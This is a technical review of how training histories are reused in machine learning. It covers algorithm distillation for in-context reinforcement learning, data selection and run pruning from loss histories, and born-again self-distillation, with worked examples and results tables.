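Suppose the goal is three cells to the right of the centre and two cells up, and the context holds four episodes, or 80 steps. The context is empty when the first episode starts, then fills with coordinates, actions and rewards of zero as the student searches. If the student goes left and misses the goal, the 20 steps of that episode show only which cells do not contain it. Those steps are still in the context when the second episode begins, so the student can search somewhere else.

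By a late episode, the context holds several routes that end at the goal cell, each followed by repeated rewards of 1. The goal is five moves from the start, so a perfect episode earns about 16. The student's weights haven't changed since the first episode, but it can get close to that score by repeating its best route without the detours.

Laskin and colleagues also used a harder version with a 17 by 17 grid and only one reward per episode. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which were in the training data. In Watermaze, the agent looks for a hidden platform in a three-dimensional room and receives images instead of coordinates. The 2,000 histories for the grid tasks came from A3C, an algorithm that gathers experience with many copies of an agent at once, and the 4,000 for Watermaze came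 from DQN.

### The same student, trained on experts

Expert distillation tests whether the student just learns to play well, which would make the records of bad play unnecessary. It uses the same transformer, context length and loss, but trains only on data from agents that have finished learning.

The comparison below includes a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms, like levers on slot machines, and must learn which pay best. During training, the better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time. The source algorithm was UCB, which favours arms that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. RL² is a network with a recurrent memory that trains directly in the environments, here for a billion steps. It serves as an approximate upper limit on performance.

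| Task | Algorithm distillation | Expert distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, odd arms usually better | Learns reliably | Better than guessing, but poor |
| Bandit, even arms usually better | Nearly as good as UCB | Does not learn |
| Dark Room, both sizes | Ends level with RL² | Stays flat or gets worse |
| Key-to-Door | Near-optimal, level with RL² | Improves slightly |
| Watermaze | Ends within 13% of RL² | Does not learn |

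The gap is large, and the results are averages over five trained students with 20 test runs each. The students also cannot have only memorised that odd arms give rewards, because they would then have done badly on the reversed bandit.

In Dark Room the goal is never more than eight moves from the centre, so a perfect expert gets a reward by the eighth step of every episode. A student trained on such data never sees a failed search. On a new task it has to search, and its first failure creates a context unlike any in its training data. Ma and colleagues' formula covers only contexts that can occur in that data, so it does not apply here. The small gain in Key-to-Door fits this explanation, because each episode there starts from a random cell and the student sometimes lands next to the key.

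In a second experiment, Laskin and colleagues filled the students' contexts with episodes from various points of a source agent's training on an unseen Dark Room task, from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained student improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the policy shown in its context. The other student kept improving until it was optimal or nearly optimal. Lack of exploration therefore cannot fully explain the expert-trained student's limited improvement, because many of these contexts already contained rewards. However, mediocre play was still unfamiliar to that student.

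The control cannot show whether failed attempts or gradual improvement matters, because expert data lack both. Later work suggests that the student can do without improvement if it gets better labels. Jonathan Lee and colleagues' Decision-Pretrained Transformer (2023) learns to predict the best action for each situation from contexts that may be entirely random, and it too can learn new tasks in context. Expert labels on a beginner's experience can thus be enough, but someone has to know the best actions.

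### How many episodes, and how many tasks

Context length strongly affects how well the student learns. In Key-to-Door, the first signs of learning appeared when the context held roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. With one episode of context, a student starting a new attempt can still see most of the previous one. Earlier transformers for games, such as the Decision Transformer, used contexts much shorter than an episode. Laskin and colleagues suggest this is why nobody had seen them learn by trial and error.

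The variety of training tasks also matters. Students trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not learn in context. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

The student also needed fewer steps on a new task than its source algorithm. Part of this gain comes from how steps are counted. A3C's 100 copies share what they learn, so the history of a single copy, which the student imitates, improves with the experience of all of them. To remove this advantage, Laskin and colleagues trained A3C with one copy on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, and kept every tenth episode. The thinned histories improved ten times as fast, and the student again learned much faster than the source. However, *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that in-context learning becomes unstable when the histories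 are too sparse.

The source still reached slightly higher final scores. The comparison also leaves out the training data, which amounted to as many as 204.8 million steps in the single-copy experiment. The method is worthwhile only if the student then faces many new tasks.

### Histories without a learner

The most obvious drawback of this method is that it requires training thousands of agents to produce data. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, simulated the learning instead. They made a finished policy act at random with probability ε, which started at 1, so that every action was random, and fell slightly after each step. The resulting record looks like that of a beginner becoming an expert, although no learning took place.

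Students trained on these records learned new tasks in all three environments tested. They could even outdo the best behaviour in their data. When Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering ε early, so that the final policy was only 40% as good as an optimal one in Dark Room and 50% as good in the other two, the scores were:

| Task | Best policy in the data | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
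| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

This may be partly because the remaining errors were random. An expert that acts at random half the time still moves towards the goal more often than in any other direction, so a student can pick out the right move. The systematic errors of a real learner would be harder to remove. When the best policy in the data reached only 15% of the optimal score in Key-to-Door, the data contained too few examples of opening the door, and the student failed.

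The speed of the simulated learning mattered too. In Key-to-Door, students did best when ε declined over 2,000 episodes per goal. A 200-episode decline left too little exploration in the data, and with declines of 4,000 or 10,000 episodes the improvement was probably too slow to show up within the context. Learning histories therefore seem to be useful because they show play improving on the same task, whether or not an agent really learned along the way. The method requires a reasonably good policy for every training task. For the two grid tasks, Zisman and colleagues wrote programs that had access to the goal's location.

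### A pattern matcher inside the transformer

Training can also be unstable. A student may learn to use its context and later lose this ability as it starts to store the training tasks in its weights instead. The loss is a poor indicator of whether the student has the ability.

In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built part of the ability into the network. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds earlier places in the context matching the present one and passes on what followed them. In Dark Room, this could mean finding earlier visits to the same cell and what happened next. Transformers usually develop such heads during training, but Zisman and colleagues hard-coded the matching and let the network learn how to use it.

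On Dark Room with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories, a random search found a near-optimal modified student after trying just over 20 combinations of settings, compared with more than 400 for ordinary algorithm distillation. In Key-to-Door, the modified student learned to solve new tasks from 7.5 million steps of data, while Laskin and colleagues used 204.8 million, about 27 times as many. Most of that difference comes from using histories of 200 episodes instead of 2,000, and the source algorithm was also different. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary student trained on the same small dataset, which never got close to optimal play with any of the settings the search tried.

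With only 10 training goals, neither version could handle new ones, so the matcher cannot make up for a lack of variety. The experiments show that good settings are easier to find, but not whether the ability would survive longer training, because every run stopped after 10,000 updates.

### Inherited habits

A transformer that perfectly imitates the algorithm it was trained on also reproduces that algorithm's faults. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that algorithms such as PPO are designed to change their policy only in small steps. An agent that has just found the goal may therefore need many more episodes before it returns there reliably, and a transformer trained on its history learns to be just as slow.

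Their remedy is to plan with the same transformer, which also learns to predict the next observation, the reward and the total reward still to come. Before acting, it samples several possible actions, predicts where each would lead and takes the most promising one. The environment's behavior does not depend on how slowly the source learned, so these predictions need not reproduce its slow learning.

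On five robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, planning raised the average success rate of algorithm distillation only from 82% to 84%, and that of a related method, the In-context Decision Transformer, from 92% to 97%. When the histories came from another source algorithm, SAC, which Son and colleagues had not tuned for these tasks, the In-context Decision Transformer succeeded 34% of the time without planning and 36% with it. The quality of the histories mattered far more than planning. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), likewise calls the distribution of histories the "critical design variable".

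Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced real learners with a teacher they wrote themselves. In their tasks, an agent also incurs costs, for instance for touching a hazard, and should keep them within a budget. Earlier students, trained on the histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, had negative scores throughout on two simulated running tasks. Such histories show a policy improving, but they do not show how to search for a hidden goal at low cost. The new teacher searches until its first reward or cost, then switches to an expert policy suited to the remaining budget.

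Students of this teacher averaged 207 and 351 on the two running tasks in their last three episodes, but one student exceeded its budget in 36% of episodes, so safe behaviour in the data evidently does not guarantee a safe student. The teacher also needs its own search procedure and experts for each environment, whereas much of the original method's appeal is that it works with the logs of any learning algorithm.

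A student that behaves like its source may use a different algorithm internally. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, distilled three algorithms, including UCB and Q-learning, whose internal quantities they could calculate exactly. The students' actions closely matched those of the originals, and their activations contained much of the information that the originals track, but such tests cannot identify a unique internal algorithm.

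The Q-learning student deteriorated more than the UCB student on longer runs. UCB needs only counts and sums, while Q-learning updates its estimates from other estimates, so errors may spread. Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward is lost to imperfect imitation, but the limit grows with the length of the run. A 1% mismatch at every step for 100 steps could, in the worst case, eliminate the entire reward.

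### A compressed memory for longer histories

Most tasks of practical interest have episodes far longer than 20 or 50 steps. A transformer compares every item in its context with every other, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Laskin and colleagues named this as the method's main limitation.

Ma and colleagues' recurrent algorithm distillation, from September 2026, keeps recent steps in full and compresses older ones. In Dark Room, the student holds up to 25 steps. When these are full, a second transformer condenses them, along with the existing long-term memory, into 15 vectors. A learned gate g then mixes the new summary into the old memory:

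new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × (summary + correction)

The five most recent steps stay, the rest make room for new ones, and the cycle repeats. However long the student practises, its input never grows beyond a fixed size. Counting the observation, action and reward of each step as separate tokens, the savings were:

| Task | Ordinary context, tokens | Recurrent version, tokens | Computation per action, relative to ordinary |
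|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a delay | 900 | 165 | 16% |
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 19% |
| Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 42% |
| Meta-World | 1,200 | 300 | 7% |

The recurrent version scored higher than ordinary algorithm distillation in Dark Room and Key-to-Door, and generally matched it on Meta-World. The delayed bandit tests memory most directly. The student pulls arms 50 times, goes through a series of meaningless steps without reward, and then pulls arms 50 more times. An ordinary student with a short context lost its early results during the delay and had to start exploring again. The recurrent student kept its early results and performed about as well as UCB, even when the delay was 100 or 200 steps instead of the 50 used in training.

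An ordinary student with a long context handled 50 steps but did much worse with 100 and 200, probably because it had never trained on contexts that long. Its window could hold even the longest of these runs, so it had not lost the early results. The recurrent student avoids the problem because its input always stays within the size it trained on.

The savings apply only after training. On the delayed bandit, the recurrent student needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, on top of 20,000 to prepare the compressor. The ordinary long-context student had overtaken the short-context one after 25,000 to 30,000 updates. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation, because gradients must pass back through a chain of compressions. A better memory also doesn't make up for poor source data. In Key-to-Door, both versions scored below the Decision-Pretrained Transformer,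 which learned from the optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the PPO agents that produced the histories.

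## Loss histories that choose the data and the runs worth continuing

Algorithm distillation needs a full record of an agent's actions and rewards. A loss history is much smaller, with one number per example for each pass through the data, or one number per step for the whole run. Teams can use the loss histories of single examples to choose training data, and those of whole runs to decide which runs to stop early.

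### Three examples over five epochs

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count "forgetting events", in which a network classifies a training example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so they check an example only when it appears in a batch. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again.

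Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is pₑ at the end of epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

mean (confidence): μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

spread (variability): σ = √[ Σ (pₑ − μ)² / E ]

Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset. Three examples illustrate this, all from a task with two possible answers, where a probability above 0.5 means the model is right.

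| Example | Probability of the right answer, epochs 1 to 5 | Mean | Spread | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The model always gets example A right, so A is easy and the model probably needs few examples like it. The model keeps changing its answer on B, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call ambiguous. It never gets C right, and C may have the wrong label or may just be too hard for this model. A and C both have zero forgetting events, so Toneva and colleagues rank examples that the network never learns as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

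The mean and the spread do not depend on the order of the values. An example with values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 has the same mean and spread as B but no forgetting events, because the model learned it late and then kept getting it right.

### Which examples a model can do without

Toneva and colleagues compared five training runs on CIFAR-10 and found that 31% of the training images were unforgettable in all five. The figure was 92% for the simpler MNIST digits. They then removed images from the training set, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained the network from scratch. The network did about as well without 30% of CIFAR-10 or 80% of MNIST. When they removed images at random instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell quickly.

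A further experiment suggests why. In it, a network trained alternately on 5,000 unforgettable images and 5,000 forgettable ones. While it trained on the forgettable images, its accuracy on the unforgettable ones hardly fell, so it seems to learn from the forgettable images most of what it would learn from the unforgettable ones.

Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only a third of the data. Their main test used WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. They also tested the models on WSC, a similar set of problems that other researchers had collected.

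| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The third with the highest mean | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| A third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| The third with the lowest mean | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| The third with the largest spread | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Ambiguous examples were the best third to keep on both tests, and on WSC, training on them gave better results than training on the full dataset. But a model can't learn from ambiguous examples alone if there are too few. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than guessing, while one trained on a random 17% still learned. When a tenth of the ambiguous examples were replaced with easy ones, the model did better than the one trained on the random selection.

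### Wrong labels and hard examples

A rule that favours difficult examples also favours mislabelled ones. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and found that the most forgotten images were the mislabelled ones. With the original labels, removing 5,000 images usually hurt performance more if the network had forgotten those images more often. This trend reversed for some of the most forgotten images, which may have been mislabelled or too unusual to be useful.

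Swayamdipta and colleagues tried to find such errors automatically. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier to tell flipped examples from clean ones using only the mean probability. It did so perfectly. They then ran it on the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. Of the examples it had flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

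So between a quarter and a third of the flagged examples were fine. A low, flat history like C's is a good reason for a person to check the label, but deleting such examples automatically would also remove rare cases that the model has yet to learn. Cleaning can also make little difference, as it did for WinoGrande, where the classifier flagged only 31 of about 40,000 examples.

### Borrowing a smaller model's history

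Cartography requires a complete run on all the data before anyone can choose a subset. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, take the histories from a much smaller model instead. Their method is for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a specialised dataset:

1. Fine-tune a small model and record the loss of every example at regular intervals.
2. Treat each loss history as a point with one coordinate per check, and group nearby points into clusters, 100 in the main experiments.
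3. Draw the same number of examples at random from each cluster. If a cluster is too small, take all of it and share the rest of the budget among the larger ones.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the chosen examples.

Suppose three clusters have 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and the budget is 150. The smallest cluster has fewer examples than an equal share of 50, so S2L takes all 10 of them and 70 from each of the others. A random sample would take about 1, 14 and 135. Unlike cartography, S2L can also separate B from the example the model learned late, because their losses differ at the second and fifth checks.

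Yang and colleagues argue that examples with similar loss histories have similar gradients, so a model needs only some of them. Their theorem assumes that the small and large models have similar loss histories, and its upper bound on the difference between gradients stays above zero even if the histories are identical. Two problems can have the same loss throughout training and still change the weights in different ways. In practice, though, most clusters of problems with similar loss histories contained mainly problems on one topic.

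They tested the method on MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 maths problems with solutions. They used loss histories from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to choose training data for one with 410 million. The larger model did better when trained on 30,000 examples, or 11% of the data, than when trained on all of it. This saved no training time, because both runs had the same number of steps. The model went through the smaller set about 26 times, compared with three times for the full set.

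The comparison with random selection is clearer for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. Each subset had 50,000 examples, and training again took the same number of steps as on the full data.

| Training data | Average, three tests close to the training data | Average, three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| S2L 50,000 | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 | 55.1% | 57.7% |

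Yang and colleagues also halved the training time by using half the data for the same number of epochs. Phi-3-mini did about as well as with the full data. Llama-2-7B gained 1.4 points on the first group of tests and lost 2.2 on the second, mostly because its score on simultaneous equations dropped from 50.2% to 31.9%. This comparison has no random baseline, so some of the saving may just mean that MathInstruct contains more data than these models need.

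### Successors, and whether the choice transfers

The closest successor to S2L handles models that take in both images and text. In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories*, Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) replace the loss with a measure of how strongly the text attends to the image. They record this measure for each example at several checkpoints of a small model, cluster the examples by their histories, and from each cluster take the examples whose values fluctuate least. Their method, XMAS, discarded 50% of the LLaVA-665k dataset and 85% of Vision-Flan without lowering a 7-billion-weight model's average performance on ten benchmarks. It was the only method in their comparison that beat random selection at different subset sizes on both datasets.

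STAFF, a data selection method for language models, starts with a small model's scores and then also uses the target model. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), it reduces selection overhead by up to 70.5%, a best-case figure that gives little indication of typical savings.

These methods all depend on a small model being a good guide to a large one. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 was about as good a guide for a Pythia model as a smaller Pythia was. Results for other selection methods are mixed:

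- *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reports that models with just 135 million weights can select examples for larger ones.
- In *SPICE* (2026), small models chose good data for models with over 70 billion weights from the same family, but Llama 2 chose worse data for Qwen2 than Qwen2 chose for itself.
- *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gets better results by compressing the target model. A 1.5-billion-weight version of a Qwen3 model was a better guide than a separately trained model with 1.7 billion.

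A small model's training settings can matter as much as its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 whole datasets by the loss of a model with 125 million weights. When they trained this model at a standard learning rate, its ranking differed greatly from the ranking given by a carefully tuned model with 1 billion weights. When they lowered the small model's rate by a factor of at least 30, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95.

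Wang and colleagues explain this with a single step of gradient descent. For a learning rate η, the validation loss changes by roughly −ηa + η²c/2, where a measures how well the training gradient matches the validation gradient and c depends on the curvature. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and c = 10, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 against 0.0079. At η = 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.07 against 0.05. They did not test the selection of single examples, but the same problem could affect any loss history from a small model.

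### Random selection at the same total cost

Random selection is hard to beat, even ignoring the compute used by the first run. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights on three question-answering datasets. They compared five ways of selecting difficult examples, including the mean and spread from cartography. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. The spread did well on one dataset with both models, but no difficulty score reliably beat random selection.

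The reason seems to be coverage. Pandia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from that of the full data. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They then picked one example from each of many clusters, ignoring difficulty. This only matched random selection on the single-task datasets, but it beat every other method on Tülu 3, a broad mixture of tasks. S2L's equal sampling from clusters may help for the same reason.

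Most of these comparisons give every method the same amount of data and leave out the time spent choosing it. The table below includes that time. Its figures are percentages of the time for a full run of the target model, and they assume that training time is proportional to the amount of data.

| Method | Data kept | Cost of choosing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events from ResNet-18, used for a WideResNet | 70% | 25% | 95% |
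| Cartography with the target model | 33% | 100% | 133% |
| S2L, 70 million weights for 7 billion | 50% | a little over 1% | about 51% |
| XMAS on LLaVA-665k | 50% | about 33% | about 83% |

The first row uses the training times that Toneva and colleagues give, two hours for ResNet-18 and eight for WideResNet. For XMAS, Naharas and colleagues report that training was 1.2 times as fast with selection included, and the selection time is derived from that figure.

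The last column also gives the share of the data that random selection could use with the same compute. A fair test would therefore compare the half of the data that XMAS selects with a random 83%, and the data chosen by forgetting events with a random 95%. This is much less of a problem for S2L, because its small model needs so little compute that subsets of equal size take nearly equal compute. S2L's three-point lead over random selection with Phi-2 is probably the best evidence that a loss history can be worth the compute needed to collect it, but that lead comes from one dataset and from runs as long as full training.

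Cartography doesn't save computing time for someone who needs only one model, since the first run already produces a model trained on all the data. The method makes more sense if many runs will use the same data. With ten later runs, the total computing time, including the first run, averages 43% of a full run for each. Random selection needs no first run, so it could use 43% of the data instead of 33% in the same computing time.

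### Learning progress during the run

Another way to avoid paying for a first run is to use losses from the run in progress. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, use them to decide which task a network should practise next. Their simplest signal, prediction gain, is the drop in loss on a batch after one training step on that batch:

gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

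where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step. The program divides the gain by the time the batch took. If a long batch takes ten units of time and lowers its loss from 2.0 to 1.7, it earns 0.03 per unit. A short batch that takes two units and lowers its loss from 1.2 to 1.1 earns 0.05, so its task is the better choice for now. The choice among tasks works like the bandit problem, with each task as an arm. Tasks that have recently earned more come up more often, and a small share of random choices keeps the others in play.

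Unlike a difficulty score, this signal should give low priority both to tasks the network has mastered and to tasks it can't yet learn. But the signal is biased, because a training step on a batch tends to lower the loss on that batch even if the network learns nothing general. Measuring the gain on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but adds noise. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, the biased version still worked better than the unbiased one. With it, the network learned faster and completed more tasks than it did when tasks were chosen uniformly at random.

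In another test, the network had to copy a string of bits several times, with 169 combinations of length and repeats. Training only on the hardest combination failed completely. Choosing tasks with a signal based on growth in the network's complexity let the network learn it about twice as fast as choosing them uniformly. Loss-based signals were only somewhat faster than uniform choice, and several other signals did worse. Graves and colleagues call uniform choice a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suspect that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its gradients even when tasks are chosen uniformly.

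### When learning curves cross

When a team trains many versions of a model and needs only the best, it can use successive halving, which trains them all briefly, then repeatedly drops the worst half and trains the rest for longer. Starting with 16 runs, the team could drop half of the remaining runs after epochs 1, 2, 4 and 8. Bringing the last run to epoch 16 would then take 48 epochs of training in total, instead of 256 for all 16 runs.

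Halving can drop a run that starts slowly but would later take the lead. Suppose one run's accuracy after t epochs is 90 − 40/t percent and another's is 95 − 75/t percent. After five epochs the first leads, 82% to 80%. After 20 epochs the second leads, 91.25% to 88%, but halving at epoch 5 would have removed it.

Learning-curve extrapolation fits a formula to the accuracies so far and ranks the runs by their predicted final values. In this example, the accuracies at epochs 4 and 5 determine both curves exactly. But if the slower run's measured accuracy at epoch 5 is 79% instead of 80%, the formula predicts 87.25% at epoch 20, and the method drops the better run. Methods such as LCNet reduce this sensitivity by learning the usual shape of learning curves from many earlier runs.

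Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, copies strong runs as well as stopping weak ones. At intervals, a weak run copies a strong one's weights and settings, then changes the settings slightly, for instance by raising or lowering the learning rate by 20%. The settings can therefore change during training, unlike in a search over fixed settings. The method still selects runs by their current performance. Lowering the learning rate often brings a quick gain, so a run that does this too early may spread its settings through the population even if they are worse in the long term.

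### Forecasting the winner from checkpoints

*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* shows that early rankings can become a worse guide to the final ranking partway through training. Among 192 image networks of different widths, the ranking after epoch 10 agreed with the final one on about 91% of pairs. By epoch 50, halfway through training, agreement had fallen to about 78%.

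The method in this study forecasts each run's final accuracy and stops the runs with the lowest forecasts. It learns to make these forecasts from completed runs in the same collection. Its inputs are the run's accuracy and loss so far and simple statistics of the weights, such as their mean and variance. The researchers tested it on recorded runs, so they knew how well each discarded model would have done. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best model in the original population and the best surviving model.

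| Basis for the ranking | Six collections of simple image networks | Three collections with larger differences |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 0.51 | 6.43 |
| Fitted learning curve | 0.62 | 6.89 |
| LCNet | 0.56 | 2.47 |
| Learned forecast, accuracy and loss history | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Learned forecast, weight statistics | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Learned forecast, both | 0.54 | 0.17 |

In the simple collections, the top models performed almost equally well, so there was little to gain. In the other three, most of the improvement came from learning how past accuracy and loss curves had continued. Adding weight statistics closed most of the remaining gap, but these may partly reflect a network's width, which the team would know anyway. The researchers did not test a forecaster that receives the width directly, which would settle this.

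The forecaster also requires a set of finished runs from a similar population before its first use. A team that regularly trains such populations already has them. For a single search, training those runs could take more compute than the pruning saves.

### One number per step

Even a single logged quantity can contain some information about what is happening inside a network. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) turn each short stretch of a log into a point whose coordinates are the values at fixed intervals. They count how many other points lie within a distance r of a typical point. If the count grows in proportion to r^d, the record has dimension d. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve (d = 1) and quadruples it on a surface (d = 2). A lower dimension indicates simpler behaviour.

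Freezing all but the last layer of an image network lowered the dimension of its weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and concentrated the updates in fewer directions. Setting half the weights of a smaller network to zero also lowered the dimension, but it spread the updates over more directions. A fall in the dimension can therefore be a sign that something has changed, but it isn't enough to identify the change.

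The measure was also useful for choosing among image networks trained without labels. Picking the network whose gradient size had the highest dimension late in training gave an accuracy that was, on average, only 0.41 points below the best available. Simpler measures were at least as good for warning of sudden spikes in the loss. In a small transformer, the dimension of the loss gave advance warning of 22 of 23 spikes, while a measure of how much the loss jumps from step to step gave warning of all 23, with the same rate of false alarms.

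## Earlier versions of a model as its teachers

Unlike a loss history, a checkpoint can still process new inputs, so a later model can learn from its outputs and feature maps. The teacher may be a finished model, a running average of the weights so far, or a checkpoint from hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. The later model learns to match one version at a time, whereas in algorithm distillation it learns to imitate an agent's progress through a whole run.

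### A finished model teaches a fresh copy

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network until it stopped improving, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to match the first one's output probabilities on the same images. The second network could then teach a third. This method, called distillation, had mostly been used to compress a large model into a smaller one, but here the teacher and student were the same size, and the student usually performed better. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of DenseNet, a type of image network.

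| Weights in the network | Teacher | Student | Student from other random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.61% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.62% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.26% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.13% |

All eight students beat their teachers, although about half of the smallest network's gain came from the choice of random weights. On the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Further generations brought uneven gains that soon levelled off. Two small language models also improved, with perplexity falling from 80.05 to 76.97 and from 71.87 to 68.56, but both needed the true next words as well as the teacher's probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that this is because the image teachers fitted their training data almost perfectly and the language teachers did not.

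Averaging the predictions of several generations lowered the error further, to 14.9% for the largest DenseNet. But *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging generations works less well than averaging the same number of independently trained models, and a 2020 review, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, reports the same. Independent training is therefore probably better for someone who can train three models and use them together. The born-again method makes more sense for someone who needs a single model.

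### Why the student can do better

The student is trained on the same images as its teacher, so any improvement must come from better use of the data. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explain the improvement as regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler solutions.

They study a learner that picks the simplest function that fits its targets to within a set tolerance. Such a function is a sum of fixed patterns, some smooth and some wiggly. Compared with the targets, training multiplies the strength of pattern k by

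dₖ / (dₖ + c)

where dₖ is larger for patterns that the penalty favours, usually the smooth ones, and c depends on how strong the penalty is. The student's targets are the teacher's predictions, so the same shrinking happens again.

Suppose the true pattern is smooth, with strength 1, and label noise adds a wiggly pattern with strength 0.5. Let d be 1 for the smooth pattern and 0.1 for the wiggly one, while c stays at 0.1.

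| Model | Smooth pattern (ideal: 1) | Wiggly pattern (ideal: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| First student | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| Second student | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.066 |
| Third student | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.101 |

The first student improves because it loses more noise than signal. By the third student, little noise remains, and the loss of signal makes it worse than the original teacher. A single round with a stronger penalty is not equivalent to repeated rounds. In this example, even the best c for one round leaves an error of 0.055. In the full theory, c also rises as the targets shrink, until the learner outputs zero everywhere.

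Mobahi and colleagues saw this rise and fall when they fitted noisy samples of a sine curve, and again in image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over chains of more than ten rounds, accuracy on the training images dropped, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Networks that stopped training early at the same loss had different test accuracies from the self-distilled ones, so self-distillation does more than cut training short. Language models can also deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own outputs, a problem known as model collapse.

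The theory assumes a squared-error loss and a kind of learner that only very wide networks resemble. The extra regularisation helps only if the noise is mostly in patterns that it penalises heavily.

An older explanation is that the teacher's probabilities contain extra information, such as how much a fox looks like a dog. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) relies on this idea, but shifts training towards the true labels late in the run so that the teacher's mistakes do not limit the student. Furlanello and colleagues tested the idea by shuffling the teacher's probabilities among all the answers except the most probable one. The students still improved by 0.38 points on average across the four DenseNets, compared with 0.99 when the probabilities were left intact. Training students on the true labels, with more weight on examples where the teacher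 was confident, gave a gain of only 0.11. So similarities between classes seem to account for more than half of the benefit, and the rest could well be regularisation.

*Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) argues instead that features become richer from one generation to the next. The 2020 review adds that some forms of self-distillation lead to flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. Both accounts may be compatible with regularisation, but neither obviously predicts that accuracy will fall after several rounds. The theory of Mobahi and colleagues does predict this, which is the best reason to favour it.

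A teacher can help even if it is less accurate than the student would be on its own. A DenseNet with 17.69% error after ordinary training reached 16.79% when it learned from a different type of network with 19.08% error. A teacher with 30.05% error was too weak, and its student ended at 24.93%.

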